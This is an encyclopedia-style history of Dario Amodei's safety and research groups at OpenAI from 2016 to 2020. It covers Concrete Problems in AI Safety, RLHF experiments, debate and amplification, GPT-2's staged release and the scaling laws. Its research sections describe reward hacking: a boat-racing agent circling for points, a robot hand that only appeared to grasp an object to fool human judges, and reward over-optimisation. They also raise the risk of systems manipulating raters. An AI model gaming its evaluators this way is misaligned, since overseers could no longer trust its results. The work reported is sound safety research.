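# Dario Amodei's safety team at OpenAI, 2016–2020, and the departure that founded Anthropic

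## Who was on the team and who led what

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that began in December 2015 as a small nonprofit laboratory. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who had moved into machine learning, led its safety research from 2016 and later directed much of its research as a whole. People in and around his groups developed ways to train AI systems from human judgements, measured how language models improve as they grow, and built GPT-2 and GPT-3, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Many of them resigned around the turn of 2021, and most of those went to Anthropic, the new company that Amodei and several of them founded. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

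### A laboratory of about fifty people

Sam Altman and Elon Musk were OpenAI's first co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Donors committed $1 billion, though OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI had 45 people around January 2017, according to its *Team update*. That July, Amodei told Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that it had about 55.

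In their launch statement, the founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the press release as Conn (2015) reproduced it the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's own copy now ends that phrase at "as possible", without "safely".

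Amodei gave Wiblin two reasons why such a laboratory would want safety researchers. OpenAI's leaders believed that working on AI safety requires being at the forefront of AI, and that whoever is at the forefront is better placed to build safety into the final system, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Amodei thought AGI would definitely arrive at some point, and he saw no reason in principle why it could not destroy humanity if its makers handled safety badly enough. He did not think this was the likely outcome, and he thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as it drew nearer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm.

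This work was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in the same city. OpenAI approached it about funding for safety research, and in March 2017 received a larger offer of $30 million over three years in general support. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Amodei, who led the safety team, and his colleague Paul Christiano were its technical advisers, that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

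### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The team's starting agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came out in June 2016, a month before Amodei joined OpenAI. It set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were then at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. Of the six authors, only John Schulman gave OpenAI as his employer.

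Amodei told Wiblin that he had been unhappy with the existing writing on AI safety, which focused on abstractions such as utility functions and offered little to act on. Most machine learning researchers thought the subject was about machines rising up against their makers. His worry came from speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech does very well with American accents but terribly with British or Indian ones, and it gives no sign that it is failing. The plan was to look for problems with a small version that researchers could test now and a large version that would matter for AGI. Olah (2016) gave the same reason for the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, published the day the paper came out, writing that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

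The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and repeating those that earn reward. Two of the five problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong reward. One is negative side effects. A robot that earns reward only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that route is quicker, and nobody can list every object it should leave alone. The other is reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for finding no mess can disable its own vision, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from the people who would point out new messes. Amodei soon had a real case in a boat-racing game where the score came from hitting targets along the course. The program he trained circled in a small lagoon full of targets and never finished the race.

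Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when its designer knows what is wanted but can't practically check the system's behavior often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only occasionally and has to behave well in between. A year later, the first experiments in training from human feedback addressed both this problem and reward hacking.

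The remaining two problems can appear even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without disastrous errors. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with surroundings that differ from those in training, since habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

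For each problem, the paper proposes experiments and possible remedies, and it often describes a remedy's flaws. To discourage side effects, a designer could subtract a penalty for changing the environment, measured as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state *s*ᵢ and the initial one *s*₀. A robot with this penalty would resist every change, including those that other people make. The designer could instead compare the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future if it stood still, so that the penalty excludes changes that would have happened anyway. But stopping can do harm, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to penalise "empowerment", an information measure of how precisely an agent's possible actions control its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent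 can only press it or not. Amodei and colleagues called these approaches preliminary.

The paper did not convince everyone at OpenAI. Amodei said in 2017 that most colleagues thought the issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet. Some saw the results as ordinary machine learning with no clear link to AGI, and he conceded that they might be right.

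### From safety lead to vice president

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, and OpenAI introduced him as a co-author of the paper in a staff announcement that summer. By November 2017 his title was "Team Lead for Safety Research", according to TWIML AI's podcast episode *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). In the episode, he described the team's two areas as robustness and alignment. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

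Amodei became research director in September 2018 and vice president of research in December 2019. Those months come from a copy of his CV on the recruiting site StrategyBrain, which is weak evidence alone but consistent with better sources. In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe him as research director during the early work on the GPT models. They also report that he asked for the vice presidency in 2019, and that Altman agreed and emailed the board that November. Under the terms in the email, Amodei would report directly to Altman and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever.

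Sources differ on how far Amodei directed OpenAI's research alone. When he left, OpenAI (2020) said he had jointly led the setting of its research direction with Sutskever. The CV also lists him as one of two people who set the direction, and adds that he wrote the annual research roadmap. The biography on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* page leaves Sutskever out. The account with two research leaders is better supported, since both OpenAI and the CV give it. Sources also differ on his role in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei writes on his own site that he led their development, while OpenAI credited him with "collaborating with the team".

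### The groups around him

Christiano came to OpenAI in 2016 while still a doctoral student, as Brockman announced in *Team update*, and went from intern to full-time researcher around January 2017. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026, says he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Jack Clark, a technology journalist, joined as strategy and communications director the same summer as Dario Amodei. Daniela Amodei joined in 2018. Hagey and Jin write that she first worked in engineering management and recruiting. She also co-led the language-model project with the researcher Alec Radford.

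Several other roles in the table come from a list Howie Lempel compiled from public information, including LinkedIn profiles. Lempel warned that such profiles often misstate people's contributions, and marked some entries as guesses. "Scaling laws" in the table are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computing power.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Years there | Next employer |
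|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research | 2017–2021, after an internship | Alignment Research Center, which he founded |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability research | Until 2020 | Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant; scaling laws | Until 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Fellow on the safety team, then built the scaling laws team | Until 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Joined around January 2017, left 2020–21 | Anthropic |
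| Jack Clark | Strategy and communications director, later policy director | 2016–2020 | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Engineering management and recruiting, later vice president of safety and policy | 2018–2020 | Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research lead in safety | Until 2019 | DeepMind |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team | Until 2021 | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff, safety team | Until 2020–21 | Anthropic |
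| Ben Mann | Technical staff; security and safety working groups | Until 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | Until 2021 | Anthropic |

Olah works on interpretability, which is research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute. He describes the aim as reverse engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand. In March 2020 he and five colleagues published *Zoom In*, the first article in a series on what they named circuits, in the online journal Distill. They use "feature" to mean a pattern of activity in one layer of a network, often the activity of a single neuron, that responds to something recognisable in the input, such as a curve at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, through which the network builds later features from earlier ones. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from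 Google, and found a neuron in it that responds to cars. They followed its weights back one layer to detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights also reflect the rough layout of a car, since windows excite the neuron when they appear in the upper part of its field of view and wheels when they appear in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, which makes those neurons harder to interpret. Olah's group worked out cases like this by hand, a few at a time, and presented the idea that whole networks could be understood the same way as a speculative claim.

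### A safety team with no fixed borders

In July 2017 the safety team consisted of Dario Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join within weeks. Besides technical research, they did some strategy work on how AI laboratories might cooperate with each other and with policymakers. By late 2020 several groups were working on these subjects. Christiano led the alignment group, called Reflection, and Olah led interpretability. Policy was a separate group, although Daniela Amodei oversaw both safety and policy. The scaling laws team had developed under someone who started as a safety fellow. By then Dario Amodei oversaw much more than safety.

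Whether "the safety team" left for Anthropic depends on whom one counts. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that of Reflection's seven members at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Hilton had shown Altman a draft, and in March 2026 he added a warning that OpenAI's leaders tend to make misleading statements and that many claims in the post no longer hold. The head count has held up better than the rest of the post. Lempel accepted it as literally true, but thought the picture might change if one gave more weight to senior people and counted those on other teams, or outside technical research, who may have kept OpenAI attentive to the gravest risks. Reflection had lost its leader, Christiano. The two Amodeis, who had overseen or helped to steer its work, had gone to Anthropic, as had the head of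 interpretability.

Many of the others who went to Anthropic had jobs outside safety research itself. Brown was an engineer on GPT-3, Clark and Askell worked on policy, Daniela Amodei was a manager, and Kaplan was a consultant who studied how models scale. Henighan did work on technical safety, though probably not in the alignment group, and McCandlish had a fellowship on the safety team before building the scaling laws team, as far as Lempel could tell.

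## How the team trained models from human judgements

Many goals are hard to write down as a formula. To train a robot to scramble an egg, for example, a designer has to define good scrambling in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula can lead to the kind of reward hacking that Amodei had seen in the boat race. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward.

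### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers had trained programs from human ratings before 2017, but on much simpler tasks. On harder tasks, an agent (the program that learns) may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch and score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer. The reward model then scored the agent's behaviour, so people had to judge less than 1% of it.

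Christiano and Amodei wrote the paper with Tom Brown and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had considered using feedback from a program, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from people would make the result more compelling.

The method is a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first at random.
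2. A person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair drops out.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores fit all the choices so far as well as possible.
4. The agent practises by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward. Its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

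The reward model scores each moment of a clip. If the scores for the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where exp(R) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Suppose R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1. Then exp(R₁) is 7.39, exp(R₂) is 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Totals of 5 and 4 also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

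Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make careless mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing clip 1 from 73% to 71%.

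The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. It had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the team spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and that it produced a much less elegant flip.

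On standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons from people worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' own reward formulas. The team also tried seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons for each and no access to the score, and got mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained by the same algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human time was no longer prohibitively expensive.

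Two failures mattered for later work. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model's training data didn't include the behaviour that the agent later developed, so people had to keep giving feedback as it changed. In the other failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but they could do so only because somebody had noticed the trick. Human feedback had replaced the faulty formula, but the agent could now exploit the limits of the evaluator's eyesight.

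### From robots to language

Christiano wanted to try language models next. He and Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on the idea.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Workers for the data company Scale AI read the opening of a passage and chose the best of four continuations. When the goal was a change of style, 5,000 such choices were enough to retrain the model. Labellers preferred the retrained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description.

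A language model that pursues reward alone soon stops writing language. In one test, a model that had to sound positive produced strings of words like "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model:

R(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text that follows, and r is the reward model's score. π and ρ are the probabilities of that text under the new model and the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write a given text, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the value for news summaries, the text loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty keeps the writing natural and close to the kind of text used to train the reward model.

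The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts on the discussion site Reddit and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

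Copying does keep a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For a model that had learned to imitate human summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. But the researchers also suspected that labellers were checking whether sentences appeared in the source because this was quicker than judging the summary. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

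A change to the code also accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text labellers liked least. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug reversed the drift penalty too, and the text stayed fluent. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop the process, as workers can with the cord in Toyota's factories.

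After Irving left in 2019, Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarizing Reddit posts, but used larger models and supervised the labelling much more closely. They sent out comparisons in large batches, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often labellers agreed with them. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

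The results were much better with 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for some of their lead. People still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

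To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of language models against the same one, with weaker and weaker drift penalties. At first, labellers liked the summaries more. With further training, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. It had learned from a limited range of summaries, and strong training pushed the language models towards text that it scored wrongly. Optimising for ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary, stopped working sooner and at a lower quality. The learned reward was a better but still imperfect proxy for what people want, and the drift penalty limited how far training relied on it.

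### When people cannot judge the answer

All of these experiments relied on people who could tell a good result from a bad one. Christiano and Irving expected people to be unable to do this for the tasks that would matter most. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person can't take in enough information to judge the system's decisions, and waiting years to see how the economy does is too slow. A designer might reward user satisfaction instead, but the system could then learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

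*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out what a human judge would miss. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, two agents called Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports in advance or hear every argument about both places, because each agent has a reason to raise the most damaging point against the other.

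The debate proposal depends on a claim about people, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If a clever falsehood can persuade a judge more easily than its refutation can, debate rewards the better liar. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test by experiment.

They did have a mathematical argument for how hard a question a weak judge could settle. Suppose the judge is a computer program with a modest time limit, and one agent claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge doesn't have time to count them, so the agent must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false. The opponent picks a half with a false count, the agent splits it again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a 30-digit number, this takes about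 100 rounds.

A judge with limited time can check proposed answers to problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and probably much more. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who never errs, so it is only an analogy for debates with human judges. In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the classifier, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

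Christiano and his two co-authors proposed iterated amplification, a method that breaks a hard question into easier ones. A person who can't absorb a hundred-page design document might still be able to divide a question about its risks into questions about its parts. Copies of the AI model answer those questions, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. If each round goes well, the model ends up approximating a very large team of people working together, even though no person judged a complete answer alone.

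Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the questions in place of a person, and the researchers pointed out that the experiments therefore did not show whether people can break down real problems this way.

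Recent evidence about debate with human judges is moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it. When weaker language models were the judges, the effect ranged from clear gains to losses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments with four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger. This decline is a serious weakness in a method for supervising systems more capable than the judge.

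### From research method to products

OpenAI used the summarisation method to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score highly on it. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

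InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But it also obeyed harmful requests, and when a user asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned it to the preferences of a small, mostly English-speaking group of contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. The researchers had told the contractors to favour humility, and suspected this was why the model hedged on simple questions.

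OpenAI (2022) used the same methods to train ChatGPT, released that year, and added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and attributed this to trainers' preference for long answers and to the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues had measured.

At Anthropic, Askell, Henighan, Joseph and others worked on a similar assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues updated its reward model about once a week with new human comparisons, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022), whose main ideas came from Jared Kaplan, introduced a way to replace human labels for harmfulness with comparisons by an AI model, guided by about 16 written principles. People still judge helpfulness. According to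 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic wanted to avoid the cost of human labels for harmful content and to keep the assistant from simply refusing sensitive questions, as the earlier one had. Feedback from AI has since become common. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as much cheaper than human feedback and, in initial studies, about as good or better on benchmarks.

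Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that RLHF is the tool most associated with rapid progress in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on web text. For mathematics and programming, however, developers have largely gone back to rewards they can write down, because a program can check the answer or run the code. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that human feedback still has a role where quality is subjective, the kind of task it was originally meant for. Even there, some developers now have an AI model score answers against a written list of criteria.

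### Did it help safety?

The main criticism of RLHF, made by some people concerned about AI safety, is that it brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. One of them, commenting on Christiano's 2023 post, said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter estimated its effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

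In defence of the work, Christiano said that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study its failures and build on it, and debate needs much of the same machinery. He also doubted that RLHF mattered so much to ChatGPT, because he thought imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well and the public was reacting to a chatbot that anyone could easily try. He argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back might have made later progress more abrupt.

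The InstructGPT results pose a problem for part of this defence. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training helped OpenAI's customers more than making the model 100 times larger, which suggests considerable commercial value. But that training included imitation as well as RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much imitation alone would have achieved. The commenter later argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, had failed for lack of RLHF, but relied on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

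Christiano and the commenter ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. The commenter was counting $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion, and Christiano could accept an increase of 2–5%. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made a difference of a few days. These numbers are informed guesses at best, and they measure only the harm. The benefit depends largely on whether methods such as debate eventually work on systems that people can't supervise directly, and Christiano warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. One participant in the discussion thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded researchers had done harm by helping to train large language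 models at all.

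## How the team measured and pursued scale

Human feedback training needs a language model that is already fairly capable, and Amodei expected to get one mainly by making models bigger. He had explained why in an internal essay, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he later described to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He argued that clever new techniques matter very little compared with a few basic ingredients, of which he thought he had listed seven. Four were the amount of computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of that data, and the length of training. Another was an objective that keeps driving improvement as models grow, such as predicting text or reaching a goal. The last two concerned the numerical stability that very large networks need to train smoothly.

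The essay was about AI in general, and OpenAI was also working on robots and game-playing programs at the time. Amodei said in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis. He dated the essay to 2017 but also remembered that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, had just come out, which would make it mid-2018. He was less certain at the time than the essay's title suggests. In 2019, when he first saw language models improve with scale, he put the chance that this would lead to something like human-level AI at about 50%.

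### GPT-2 and its staged release

Alec Radford had trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and Amodei recalled that models of that kind did poorly on other sorts of writing. For GPT-2, OpenAI used more than ten times the parameters and data. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. To avoid junk, the team used only pages linked from Reddit that had earned at least three points there.

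GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, but it could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little. Amodei remembered giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression. But even on familiar subjects, it wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

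OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model came out on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

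MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that opinion was split over whether the delay was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. The delay did little to stop others from building similar models. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

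In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

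*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI found some talk of misuse among people with little technical skill, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to press coverage of the February announcement. They could not rule out misuse by governments or organised criminals. With no comparison case, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release remained a recommended tactic.

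### The scaling laws

GPT-2 was much better than GPT-1, but the team could not tell from that alone how much better the next model would be. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented formulas to predict it. The team trained many transformers, the type of network used in all the GPT models, on an enlarged version of GPT-2's web data. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team also varied the shape of the networks, the length of the passages and the number of examples in each training step.

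For each model they measured the loss on new text: the same negative logarithm as for the reward model, but of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law:

L(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *N*₀ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, that depends on how the researchers divide text into tokens. For 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct token. For 15 billion it gives a loss of 1.93, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. Multiplying the parameters by ten always cuts the loss by about 16%, because 10^−0.076 is 0.84.

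The same kind of formula applies to data and computing power, as long as nothing else limits the model. The exponents determine the last two columns of the table.

| Resource | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | About 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | About 1,500 times |
| Computing power | 0.050 | 11% | About 1 million times |

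The returns from scale diminish steeply but predictably, so a laboratory could estimate how well a very expensive model would perform before paying for it. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a larger model must train on less text. But larger models also learn more from each token. The team concluded that the best model size grows as computation raised to the power 0.73, and the amount of data only as computation raised to the power 0.27. With ten times the computation, a laboratory should use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. It should also stop training early, with the loss still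 about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

Two years later, DeepMind found that this advice made models too big. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that size and data should grow equally, each with an exponent of about 0.5, so ten times the computing power should go into about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

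Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model and normally falls over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much data it would train on, and had measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the 2020 results made training on less data look less effective than it was. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

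The idea of a predictable trend has held up better than the original advice. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputed the precision of DeepMind's estimates after reconstructing part of the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule as Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, though developers now often go far beyond it because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. Amodei said in 2026 that larger training runs on text were still bringing gains, and that reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern. Sutskever was more doubtful, and said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research.

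Nobody has fully explained why the laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues called some of them "especially mysterious", and Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the reason was still unknown. The 2020 formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, where they predict a lower loss than the available data would allow. Kaplan and colleagues took this to mean the laws must break down by that point.

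### GPT-3

OpenAI followed the 2020 advice when it built GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. Their design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. OpenAI trained each one on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of that text came from a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22% came from pages linked on Reddit, and the rest from books and English Wikipedia.

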